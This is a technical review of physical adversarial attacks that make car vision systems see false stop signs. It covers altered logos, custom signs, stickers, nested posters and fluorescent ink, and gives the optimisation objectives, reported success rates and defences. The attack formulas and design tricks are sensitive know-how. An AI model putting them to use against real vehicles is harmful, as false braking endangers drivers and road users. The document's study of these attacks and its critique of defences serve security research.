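Even a classifier that estimated probabilities perfectly would sometimes have to stop a car for something that probably wasn't a stop sign. Let $p$ be the probability that the sign is real, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of stopping for a false sign and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of driving past a real one. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and carrying on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

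$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If missing a stop sign does 20 times as much harm as stopping for a false one, the car should brake whenever the probability of a stop sign is above 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore brake even if the object is 19 times as likely to be something else.

The factor of 20 is only an illustration, because the right ratio varies with the road and traffic. A false stop is more dangerous with a lorry close behind, for example. If missing a sign were only twice as bad as stopping falsely, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that the car must either stop fully or not react, but it could ease off the accelerator and wait for better images. Finally, the calculation requires a real probability rather than a softmax confidence.

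"Stop" may be a sensible answer for a red octagon without the word. Fading, snow or paint can hide the word on a real stop sign, and at 60 metres it may simply be too far away to read. If missing a real stop sign is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly, then stopping for every red octagon without a legible word does less harm than stopping for none, as long as more than one in 21 is a real stop sign. The true share is probably much higher, because worn stop signs are much more common beside roads than blank octagons. The argument is far weaker for a round red logo, because a round red sign is hardly ever a worn stop sign.

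Requiring the word STOP to be legible would prevent many false stops, but it would also reject some real signs. *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows real stop signs that are in other languages, have stickers or graffiti on them, or are partly covered by the weather. People would recognise almost all of them, but an object detector labelled them as something else. A strict check for the word would cause more signs like these to be missed.

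A loose text check can still accept the wrong word. The rule-based detector in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses border shape, colour and text, and allows for a damaged letter by accepting any word that shares at least three letters with STOP. It would also accept SLOP, the word on the hand-drawn sign that a Mazda recognised, and SHOP. It would reject the Mexican ALTO, which shares only two letters with STOP, and the Brazilian PARE, which shares one.

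Sato and colleagues tried a text check on their generated images. It caught 92% of the DeepFloyd signs with altered text and wrongly flagged 4% of proper ones. It caught as few as 40% of the images with one of the other features removed.

Even the better result looks poor when missed signs are weighed against false stops. Suppose the same rates held on the road and missing a stop sign were 20 times as bad as a false stop. For every 100 real stop signs, the check would discard 4, which would be as bad as 80 false stops. To make up for that, it would have to prevent 80 false stops, so the car would need to meet about 87 wordless look-alikes that it would otherwise have stopped for. Hardly any road has nearly as many convincing look-alikes as stop signs. A text check makes more sense as one piece of evidence among several, for example to cancel a stop when the sign is close and clearly has other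 words on it.

### Rejecting images the model does not know

A car could try to recognise images unlike anything in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution, instead of checking for the word STOP. The oldest way to do this is to reject any image that the classifier labels with confidence below a threshold. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives two reasons why this isn't enough: the range of possible unknown images is enormous, and adversarial images can receive high confidence even though they belong to no known class.

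Another option is an energy score, which uses the information that softmax throws away. One version is the quantity

$$S = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

with a low value marking an image as unknown. For scores of 9, 5 and 4, $S$ is 9.02. For 3, −1 and −2 it is 3.02, although the softmax confidence is 97.6% in both cases. A threshold at 6 would therefore reject the second image and keep the first. But if a clean stop sign scores 12 and the wordless octagon scores 9, only a threshold between the two would reject the octagon, and that threshold would also reject any dirty stop sign that scores 9.

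Distance methods record the values that known signs typically produce in the layer before the scores, and reject an image whose values are too far from those of every class. The survey describes a version that turns this distance into a probability that the image is unknown. A distance method can still accept a red octagon without the word STOP, because a network that never learned to represent the word will produce similar values for signs with and without it.

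Recent results on road signs are encouraging for objects that look clearly different from known signs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a recogniser for in-vehicle hardware that distinguishes 41 kinds of sign and can also label a sign "unknown". In one example, it detected a direction board of a type missing from its training data and labelled it unknown with 91% confidence. One example isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and a direction board looks much less like a stop sign than a red octagon does.

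*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) tests a different idea on the German signs. Separate networks predict a sign's class, shape and colour, and a set of rules states which shape and colour belong to each class. If the networks output "stop" and "round" for a round red logo, the combination breaks a rule and the method treats the image as suspicious. The simplest version reaches an AUROC above 86%, which means it ranks a random unknown image as more suspicious than a random known one more than 86% of the time. That is much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it still leaves many errors for a car that passes signs all day. A red octagon without the word STOP would satisfy every rule, since its shape and colour are correct for a stop sign.

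The most direct remedy is to add a background class, an extra training label for things that are not traffic signs. Engineers fill it with shop signs, logos and perhaps blank octagons. This should help the classifier reject objects that resemble those examples. But blank octagons are an awkward choice because they look the same as worn stop signs at a distance, so the model would learn opposite labels for nearly identical images.

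Nguyen and colleagues tested a background class against an attacker who knows about the defence and searches for images that get past it. They added their fooling images to the training set under a new label, retrained the network and then evolved new images against it. This worked quite well for photographs, with the median confidence of the new images falling from 88.1% to 11.7%. But it didn't work for handwritten digits, where new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers suspect that the artificial patterns were easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Road signs may be closer to the digits because they have flat colours and simple shapes, but that is a guess.

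Energy and distance scores have, in principle, the same weakness as the confidence score. They are also calculated from the image, so an attacker who knows the formula can search for an image that gets both a high confidence for "stop" and a normal energy or distance score.

Ma and colleagues tested several published defences on their own optimised signs. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard left 97% of genuine signs detectable but let 83% of the attacks through. ContraNet checks for a mismatch between what an image appears to mean and the features that a classifier uses. It caught attacks without text but missed those with text, even though people could not always read the text. An attacker could exploit this by adding lettering.

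Ma and colleagues still think that making models pay more attention to text is promising, because an attacker who has to print something close to STOP ends up with a sign that people recognise too. Shop signs don't change in response to a defence, so a rejection check that an attacker can defeat may still prevent many accidental phantom stops, as long as it doesn't reject too many real stop signs.

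## Logos and blank signs altered to be classified as stop signs

An attacker can deliberately alter a harmless sign until a classifier reliably mistakes it for a stop sign. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), a group based mainly at Princeton, described the attack in a short paper, *Rogue Signs*, and tested it at greater length in *DARTS*. They call it an out-of-distribution attack because it starts from something other than a road sign, such as a company logo or a blank disc.

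### Why most logos do no harm

The group's software searches each camera frame for circles and passes each one to a classifier that distinguishes 43 German road signs. The classifier is closed-set, meaning it must assign one of its known labels to every input, so it labels every round logo as some road sign. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that this normally does little harm, because the confidence is low and the label changes from frame to frame as the car moves. Their classifier labelled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59. A system that requires a confidence close to 1 and the same label in several frames would discard that detection. After the attack, the classifier labelled the same logo "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

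To check that the result didn't depend on one particular image, the researchers made 100 versions of each image with random changes in viewing angle, brightness and size. The original logos received a mixture of labels, while the altered ones mostly kept the label the attacker wanted, much as real signs kept theirs.

The argument is weaker for blank signs. Unaltered orange, white and blue discs were classified with high confidence, although the label depended on the disc's orientation and the brightness. They would have passed a confidence threshold, so only the check for a steady label protects a car from them. The Burger King video suggests that an unaltered logo can sometimes pass a real car's checks, at least for long enough that the car starts braking.

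### What the attack optimises

The attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the starting image $x$ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big)+\max\big(\|\delta\|_p,\,L\big).$$

The function $F$, called the logit loss, measures how far the classifier is from giving the wanted label $T$. It uses the scores $z_j$ that the classifier calculates before softmax turns them into confidences:

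$$F=\max\Big(\max_{j\neq T}z_j-z_T,\;-K\Big).$$

Suppose a logo scores 6 for "bicycles crossing" and 2 for "stop", with every other label lower. If the attacker's target is "stop", $F$ is 6 − 2 = 4. A change that raises the stop score to 12 and leaves the highest other score at 3 lowers $F$ to 3 − 12 = −9, unless it reaches the floor of $-K$ first. Once $F$ is at the floor, a bigger lead for "stop" doesn't lower it further.

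The constant $K$ therefore sets how confident the classifier will be. With 43 labels, a stop score that leads all the others by at least $K$ gives a confidence of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+42e^{-K}},$$

which is already 99.8% for $K=10$. Raising the threshold does little against an attacker who can simply ask for a bigger lead. The bigger lead has a price, though. When the researchers doubled $K$ in a test on altered road signs, the success rate under simulated viewing conditions rose from 36.65% to 50.91%, but the total change to the image grew by about a third.

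The mask $M$ is 1 on the sign and 0 everywhere else, so the optimiser can change only the sign and not the background, which the attacker doesn't control. The last term of the objective penalises large changes, which people are more likely to notice. Changes smaller than $L$ all receive the same penalty, because very faint ones would disappear in printing and filming anyway. The constant $c$ sets the weight of fooling the classifier relative to staying inconspicuous.

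The attack on logos aims to keep the change small. The researchers say that the change generally blends into the logo's detail, but they didn't ask other people whether they noticed it, and they recommend user studies for later work. For their custom signs, they started from a blank disc and almost entirely removed the penalty on the size of the change. The mask is shaped like a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!", and the optimiser fills it with whatever colours raise the stop-sign score. A passer-by sees an odd, colourful sign that could pass for graffiti, which hides the attack's purpose.

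### Averaging over angles, light and distance

The remaining part of the formula, the average over the functions $\tau_i$, deals with the fact that a camera never records exactly the image that the attacker computed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this technique under the name expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack raises the probability of the wanted label $y_T$ for one fixed image. Theirs raises its average over a whole range $\mathcal{T}$ of possible views:

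$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log P(y_T\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\epsilon.$$

Here $t$ is one random combination of conditions such as rotation, lighting and camera noise, and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original in that view. Each step of the search samples some random views, computes the colour change that would help in each, and adjusts the colours in the average direction. A change that helps from only one angle is mostly averaged away.

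Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, and labeled it a turtle in only two. A baseball patterned to pass for an espresso succeeded in 59. They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, so a sign altered to work from further away or in more kinds of light will usually need a more visible pattern.

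Sitawarin and colleagues averaged over random changes of perspective, brightness and size. When they left out perspective and brightness, success under simulated conditions on altered road signs fell from 36.65% to 6.26%. In the short paper, a standard attack lost 89.75% of its successes once the images were randomly changed, against 3.6% for the new method. In the full paper, they had the standard attack make larger changes, and it lost only about 52%. Its poor result in the short paper was therefore partly due to its changes being too faint.

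The pattern's coarseness probably helps too. The optimiser works on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size the classifier uses, and the researchers then enlarge the change to fit the poster. On a 30-inch sign that fills the image, each pixel becomes almost an inch wide. The pattern therefore has no fine detail that distance would blur, unlike the lettering on a real stop sign.

### The drive-by test

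The researchers first tried the attack on digital images. For each of seven logos, they randomly chose 20 road signs and made one altered version to be classified as each sign, for a total of 140 images. The classifier gave the intended label to 120 of them (85.71%). When they applied ten random changes of view to each image, the success rate was 65.07%. Altered pictures of real road signs had lower success rates, 54.34% without the changes of view and 36.65% with them, perhaps because a real sign starts with a very high score for its own label that the attack has to overcome.

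The road test used two logos, two custom signs and two altered road signs that had done well in simulation, each printed as a 30-inch poster. A car drove towards each poster at about 16 km/h from about 25 metres away, with a camera behind the windscreen. The software processed one frame in five, which at 30 frames a second gives at most about 34 classified frames per approach.

The table shows the success rates for the three kinds of sign. The "second classifier" is one the researchers had not used to compute the attack. Adversarial training is a defence discussed below.

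| Test | Logos | Custom signs | Altered road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-by, short paper | 56.60% | 95.24% | 95.74% |
| Drive-by, full paper | 52.50% | 96.51% | 92.82% |
| Drive-by, second classifier, best sign only | 32.73% | 97.71% | 96.68% |
| Digital, second classifier | 14.28% | 3.33% | 7.14% |
| Digital, after adversarial training | 11.42% | 6.67% | 2.53% |

The clearest example of a false stop sign in the study is a custom sign, a disc with the words "Hello, World" on it. The classifier labelled it "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0 in a video frame from the moving car.

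### How much the success rates show

The short paper's abstract claims success rates above 95% "in the physical as well as virtual settings", but logos reached only 56.60% on the road. The digital figures behind the claim, 99.07% and 95.50%, also come from altered road signs. Because the title mentions "malicious ads and logos", someone who reads only the title and abstract would greatly overestimate the success rate for logos.

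It is also hard to tell from these rates how often the attack would produce a stop sign, because the researchers chose the target labels at random. They gave each of seven logos 20 of the 43 possible targets, so we would expect only about three of the 140 altered logos to have "stop" as their target, and neither paper gives a separate success rate for those. The logo pictured in the drive-by test was classified as "No passing", which wouldn't make a car brake. The researchers suspect that logos did worse on the road because one of the two had a difficult target, but an average over two signs isn't enough to confirm this.

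The success rate counts only frames in which the circle-finder detected the sign. If it detected a sign in 10 of 34 frames and the classifier labeled nine of those "stop", the reported rate would be 90%, although only 26% of the processed frames contained a false stop sign. The short paper's introduction defines the rate as a share of all frames, but its results are shares of the detected ones. A car that takes a majority vote over several detected frames would reject most signs with success rates below 50% and would only narrowly accept a logo at 52.50%.

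The distance is a more serious limitation. A car travelling at 40 mph would have to brake at about 6.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop, to halt within 25 metres. To make such a car brake normally, the altered sign would have to work from much further away than this study tested. More recent experiments aren't necessarily more realistic. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered road signs printed on A4 paper, and photographed some of them from half a metre.

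The group also used a recognition system it had built itself, not one from a car. Its detector looked only for circles, although a stop sign is an octagon. A system that first checked for eight sides would probably have rejected the round logos before they reached the classifier. Attackers face a different problem with cars that use an object detector instead.

In the road test, custom signs and altered road signs fooled the second classifier about as often as the first, while logos did worse. But the researchers reported these black-box results for only the best sign of each kind. Only six of the 180 custom signs they had made digitally fooled the second classifier, so 97.71% is the rate for a sign that happened to transfer well. An attacker might find a sign like it by trying many on the target car, but without such tests would have no way of knowing which to print. The second classifier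 was also a fairly easy target, since it had learned from the same images as the first and used the same detector.

In their review *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) also conclude that attacks with printed objects usually assume full knowledge of the model (white-box access) and transfer poorly to unknown models. Most of the printed-pattern attacks on traffic signs that Yan and Yin listed five years later are still white-box.

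There is some evidence that the method can work on a production car. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, extended the method at Harman, a supplier of car electronics. They computed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, filtered them with a second classifier, printed a hand-picked few and drove a car past them on a test track. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign recognition, counting those that made it freeze for about a minute. That is impressive because they didn't know how the system worked, but the 40% applies only to signs that had been filtered and hand-picked. They used no logos or stop signs, because most commercial systems at the time recognised only speed limits.

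### Signs that look different to the driver and the camera

The full paper also describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the classifier. It uses a lenticular print, like a postcard that changes when tilted, in which a sheet of narrow lenses covers two interlaced pictures so that the viewing angle determines which one is visible. The driver is meant to see a harmless sign while the camera, mounted at a different height, records a dangerous one. Sitawarin and colleagues mounted three such signs indoors and photographed them from 1.9 metres away at three heights. The classifier correctly identified whichever sign was visible, with a confidence of 1.0. None of the pictures on the signs was a stop sign, and the test did not involve a car.

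This attack seems impractical against an ordinary car because the driver and the camera see the sign from nearly the same angle. The researchers calculate that their lines of sight must differ by at least 12.5 degrees. At 25 metres, that would put the camera about 5.5 metres above or below the driver's eyes. If a windscreen camera is half a metre from the driver's eyes, the difference reaches 12.5 degrees only within about 2.3 metres of the sign. Further away, the driver and the camera see the same picture, so the driver can notice the false sign. If the attack did work, training a better classifier wouldn't help, because the classifier would already be identifying the picture correctly.

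### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against optimised patterns is adversarial training. The loss for a training image $x$ with the label $y$ becomes

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\tilde{x},y),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of the image and $\alpha$ divides the weight between the two. Sitawarin and colleagues gave them equal weight. Their own attack takes about 60 seconds per image, much too long for training, so they used a quick method that changes every pixel once, in the direction that most increases the loss.

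The defence cut the digital success rate of altered road signs from 54.34% to 2.53%, and that of logos from 85.71% to 11.42%. The researchers conclude that logos are three to four times as effective as altered road signs against a defended classifier. The defence explains only part of that gap, because logos already succeeded about 1.6 times as often without it. The defence also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary signs from 1.5% to about 3.6%.

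Logos keep more of their effect, probably because the formula needs a correct label $y$ for each altered image, and none of the 43 labels is correct for a logo. The training therefore makes the classifier more robust to altered pictures of road signs but doesn't train it on anything else. Sixteen of the 140 altered logos still worked, and an attacker who knew which ones would need to print only one.

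### What later defences achieve

A year later, most of the same group tested stronger defences in *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019). The tests mainly used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Against an adversarially trained network, attacks that started from photographs of the ten categories produced the label the attacker wanted 22.9% of the time. Attacks that started from photographs of other things succeeded 44.9% of the time with one collection and 54.9% with another, and those that started from random noise succeeded 87.9% of the time.

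However, an unfamiliar starting image wasn't always an advantage. Attacks that began with handwritten digits succeeded only 5.1% of the time. When the attacker aimed for the label that the network considered least likely, the success rate was no more than about 12% for any collection of starting images. The difficulty of turning a particular logo into a stop sign could therefore depend on how the classifier scores that logo to begin with, though an attacker free to choose among many logos can pick a favourable one.

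Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images missed many that the attack had altered. Sehwag and colleagues set the threshold of a detector called ODIN so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered unfamiliar images, but missed 81.6% of ordinary internet photographs once the attack had altered them. When the attack was allowed to change the images twice as much, ODIN missed 98.7%. A second detector missed a little under half. Both detectors rely on the classifier having low confidence in unfamiliar images, and the attack raises that confidence.

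The most promising result came from giving outside images a correct answer. The researchers added a background class $y_b$ and applied adversarial training to familiar and outside images together:

$$\alpha\,\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{in}},y)+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{out}},y_b).$$

The tilde means that each loss includes altered versions of the image. With only 5,000 outside photographs in training, the success rate of attacks that started from the same collection fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The training also gave partial protection against attacks that started from other collections. Nguyen and colleagues found that a background class alone could fail completely on simple images, so the adversarial part of the training may matter a good deal.

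For road signs, the equivalent would be to train on logos altered to pass for stop signs, labelled "not a sign". The study did not include this. The 7.4% figure also assumes that each pixel changes only slightly, but the pattern on a custom sign can be coloured freely. Mathematical guarantees, such as those attempted in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), have the same gap if they cover only changes up to a fixed size.

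Robust training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Modas and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left networks with about 80% accuracy on normal images and 52% on attacked ones. A loss near that size would be unacceptable in a car, since some of the extra errors would be missed stop signs. Tests on road signs remain inconclusive. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage on real signs, found that two methods of cleaning up an image before classification helped significantly but still left "substantial room for improvement".

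## Stickers and posters that make an object detector report a stop sign

The altered logos in the drive-by test only had to fool a classifier, because separate software had already found each sign and cut it out of the picture. An object detector both finds and classifies objects itself. In 2017 there was no good evidence that a printed pattern could fool a detector on a street, and some researchers doubted it was possible.

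In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier earlier that year. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones, and the researchers considered this result too clear to need a significance test. Stop signs that the researchers had designed and printed themselves had also failed to fool a detector outdoors.

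They think cropping explains much of the difference. The classifier had received each sign in a close-fitting crop, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so its input looked much the same from any distance. A detector draws its own boxes, often inaccurately. The usual measure of accuracy is the area a box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover, and in many tests a value of 0.5 is enough. A box of the right size can then be too far to one side by a third of the sign's width, because the shared area is 2/3 of the sign's area and the total is 4/3 of it. A pattern that works only in the middle of the box will therefore fail in many frames.

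Resolution and context may also make YOLO harder to fool than the classifier. Each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifier had, so an attacker probably has to alter more of them. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, such as the road around a sign, which a pattern on the sign can't change.

In the test, patterns computed for a classifier didn't carry over to these two detectors. A pattern computed for a detector might still work, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had produced one yet. They thought it more likely that a pattern could fool a detector occasionally, from a favourable viewpoint. Every sign in their test was a stop sign, so the objection applies most directly to attacks that hide a sign.

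For a hiding attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, computed a poster directly against YOLO v2 and stuck it over a real stop sign. The detector missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. *ShapeShifter* attacked Faster R-CNN in a similar way. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle approached a printed ShapeShifter sign from 50 metres away and its detector failed at 25 and 20 metres.

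Patterns of the kind Lu and colleagues asked for do exist, but their doubts about robustness were partly right. Outdoors, the poster made for YOLO v2 succeeded 72.5% of the time on that detector but 40.2% of the time on Faster R-CNN. In the 2026 test, the same vehicle also ran a second model that outlines objects pixel by pixel, and that model still found the sign at both distances.

### Two scores instead of one

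An appearing attack has to make a detector report an object where there is none. YOLO v2 divides each image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and considers five boxes per cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. For each box it estimates a position and size, a box confidence (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. It keeps a box only if

$$P_{\text{box}}\times P_{\text{class}}$$

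reaches a threshold, where $P_{\text{class}}$ is the probability of the likeliest class.

On a blank wall, $P_{\text{box}}$, a score that classifiers don't have, should be close to zero everywhere. To fool a detector, the attacker has to raise both $P_{\text{box}}$ and the stop-sign probability in the same box, and the pattern has to do this at whatever size and position it appears in the image.

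An appearing attack is in one respect easier than a hiding attack, because it only has to raise the stop-sign score above the threshold in one of the 1,805 boxes, while a hiding attack has to keep the score below the threshold in all of them.

### Stickers on an office wall

Eykholt and colleagues called their appearing attack a Creation Attack. Optimising the product directly might be slow, because each factor limits the effect of the other. If both are 0.01, raising the class probability to 0.5 lifts the product only to 0.005. They split the task into two stages instead:

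$$\text{maximise}\quad\begin{cases}P_{\text{box}} & \text{until it exceeds } 0.2,\\[2pt] P_{\text{stop}} & \text{after that.}\end{cases}$$

The first stage makes the detector report an object, and the second makes it label that object a stop sign. Their version of YOLO v2 used a threshold of 0.1 for the box's confidence multiplied by its stop-sign probability, so a box with a confidence of 0.2 needed a stop-sign probability of at least 50%.

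That threshold makes it easier for the attack to succeed. The paper gives YOLO v2's default as 25%, which a box with a confidence of 0.2 can't reach even with a class probability of 1. The attack might still work at the default if the first stage ran longer, but the published rates would probably be lower.

Early patterns failed as soon as the object moved to another part of the image, so the researchers placed and rotated the pattern at random during the optimisation. They also wanted smoother patterns and added a penalty called total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels:

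$$\sum_{i,j}\big|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}\big|+\big|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}\big|.$$

A fine black-and-white checkerboard has a very high total variation, while a square with one black half and one white half has a low one. From a distance, the checkerboard blurs to grey but the two halves stay distinct. The smoother patterns did work from further away.

The researchers stuck several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (about 3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding signs. Success depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

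Using several copies also makes one sticker look more effective than it is. One published frame shows four copies. If they fooled the detector independently, each would need to work in only 7% to 32% of frames to produce these totals. Copies of one pattern in the same room probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true rate for a single sticker should lie between these rates and the totals.

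The test provides little evidence of how the attack would work on roads. A car that takes a majority vote over several frames would accept the best of these results and reject the worst. A range of 3 metres leaves almost no room to brake, since even a car travelling at 15 km/h needs about that distance to stop when braking at a moderate 3 m/s². The researchers noticed that only a sign's shape, general colour and lettering remained visible at a distance, in poor light or at sharp angles, and suspected that an attack under those conditions would have to change these coarse features.

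### One pattern inside another

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tried to make an appearing attack work over a much longer approach. A poster is five times as wide in the image at 5 metres as it is at 25 metres, so at 5 metres its middle fifth is as wide as the whole poster was at 25. One pattern can hardly work at both distances, so they put a short-range pattern in the centre of a long-range one.

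The design exploits the way the YOLO v3 detector searches for large, medium and small objects separately and reports a sign if any search finds one. The attack always targets the search for small objects, which relies on the fewest pixels and is the easiest to fool. During the optimisation, the poster appears at many sizes. The optimiser may change the whole poster when it appears small, but only the centre when it appears large. The centre therefore has to work at both sizes, and the two patterns must not interfere with each other.

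At the grid cell where the poster appears, the optimiser minimises

$$1-P_{\text{box}}+\beta\sum_j\big(p_j-y_j\big)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$, and the target $y_j$ is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for everything else. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the label relative to the box. Unlike the Creation Attack, this formula raises the box confidence and corrects the label at the same time.

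The researchers printed the pattern as a poster 60 cm square and filmed it with phones. The success rate is the share of frames in which YOLO v3 reported a stop sign. On a cloudy day, the rate was over 98% at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. At 10 to 15 metres, it was over 70% for angles up to 45 degrees. From straight ahead, it stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. In sunshine, the poster worked well at 5 to 15 metres, but the rate dropped quickly beyond that, which the researchers attribute to reflections.

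They also filmed from a moving car, starting 25 metres away. On a straight road, the success rate was 63% at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads with the poster on the corner, the rates were 81% and 78% at the same speeds. All four rates would be high enough to win a majority vote if the successful frames were spread evenly over the approach.

They probably weren't, because this attack works best at close range. At 30 km/h a car covers the 25 metres in three seconds. It could stop with gentle braking of 1.4 m/s² if it reacted at once, but would need about 3.5 m/s² if it reacted only at 10 metres. At 40 mph no ordinary car could stop in 10 metres, though braking hard briefly may be just as dangerous for the driver behind. A phone video also leaves out the rest of the car's software. For example, a car with spatial memorization, which Wang and colleagues found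 in cars on sale, might need only a short run of false detections to respond.

It is easy to quote the wrong numbers from this paper. The 92.4% in its abstract comes from hiding a real stop sign indoors, and so do its transfer rates of up to 90%. For the appearing attack, the researchers ran videos of the YOLO v3 poster through four other detectors, with these results:

| Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
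|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| SSD | 0% | 8.4% |
| R-FCN | 20% | 47.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 2% | 56.2% |

SSD was generally poor at detecting small objects, and in the researchers' tests it couldn't detect even a real stop sign from more than 15 metres away. They therefore tested it on only the closer part of each video, and the poster still mostly had no effect on it. SSD may have resisted the attack partly because it is a weaker detector.

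Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes them hard to hide and easy to fake, but that doesn't explain why the poster failed indoors. Context may be the reason. In their hiding tests, a stop sign was easier to hide indoors than outdoors, and easier without its pole than with it. A detector that has learned to associate stop signs with streets might reject an unconvincing one in a laboratory but accept it by a road. Faster R-CNN doesn't fit this explanation, since its indoor and outdoor rates are nearly equal. If the explanation holds for some detectors, though, indoor tests underestimate how well appearing attacks work outdoors and overestimate how well hiding attacks do.

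### Logos that an image generator designs

A passer-by would probably notice a poster like this, even without guessing its purpose. Zhao and colleagues designed patterns that could pass for graffiti or small advertisements, but they did so only for hiding attacks. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) describes a three-way trade-off between fooling the model, escaping human notice and working under changing conditions. A pattern on a road has to be strong enough for a camera to pick up, which usually makes it visible to people too.

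Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, avoid a visible disturbance by designing a whole logo. They use an image generator, trained on logos, that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The attack adjusts $z$, but not the generator, until a traffic-sign detector reports the resulting logo as a sign.

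The optimiser minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P\big(c\mid B_i\big)+\kappa\Big(\log\frac{1}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2}-\frac12\Big).$$

The first part rewards the detector for giving the wanted label $c$ to the boxes $B_i$ that it proposes. It includes every box because nobody knows in advance which ones will land on the logo. The second part is a penalty that keeps the logo looking natural. It is zero for numbers with a mean $\mu$ of 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, like the random numbers used to train the generator. At a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.81 before it is multiplied by the weight $\kappa$. Without the penalty, the optimiser drifted to unusual values of $z$, and the logos looked artificial.

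The three detectors recognized only three broad categories of sign (prohibitory, mandatory and danger), and the researchers targeted each category in turn, so none of these logos imitated a stop sign. The study shows that natural-looking logos can make a detector report a road sign that isn't there, but it does not show that a car would brake for one.

The search found a working logo within 2,000 steps in 67% and 76% of attempts against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but in only 5% against SSD. Logos made for one version of Faster R-CNN fooled the other version 51% to 64% of the time and SSD 17% to 28% of the time.

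The researchers then printed nine logos, each 20 cm square, on ordinary paper and photographed them from six positions. The two versions of Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign in 34 of the 36 photographs of logos made for them. SSD reported one in 8 of the 18 photographs of its logos, three times with a confidence below 50%. No detector reported a sign on either of two ordinary logos.

Kotuliak and colleagues say that people can't tell these logos from the generator's normal output. They compared the pictures themselves and report no test with other viewers, but the claim is plausible because both kinds come from the same generator. The generator tends to produce large, clearly separated areas of a single colour, like those on a road sign. The attack may therefore work partly by finding logos that already resemble signs, as the Burger King logo apparently did by accident. A version aimed at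 stop signs seems feasible, but it is unknown how many logos would work.

### Ink that appears under ultraviolet light

More recently, researchers have tried to hide the pattern until the attacker wants it to appear. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) paint a blank sign with fluorescent ink that is nearly transparent in normal light. When an ultraviolet lamp makes the ink glow, a detector reports a stop sign. In the published example, a simple border drawn on the blank sign was enough. This fits the finding that detectors rely heavily on shape, and the researchers suspect that outlines on blank signs have a strong effect.

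In this black-box attack, the attacker tries many arrangements of coloured circles and keeps those that increase the product of box confidence and class probability.

The researchers recorded their road tests with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y and sent the videos to detectors on a separate computer. They didn't test Tesla's own software. The table shows how often the appearing attack succeeded as the light on the sign increased.

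| Light on the sign | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.31% | 98.66% |
| 500 lux | 98.72% | 93.41% |
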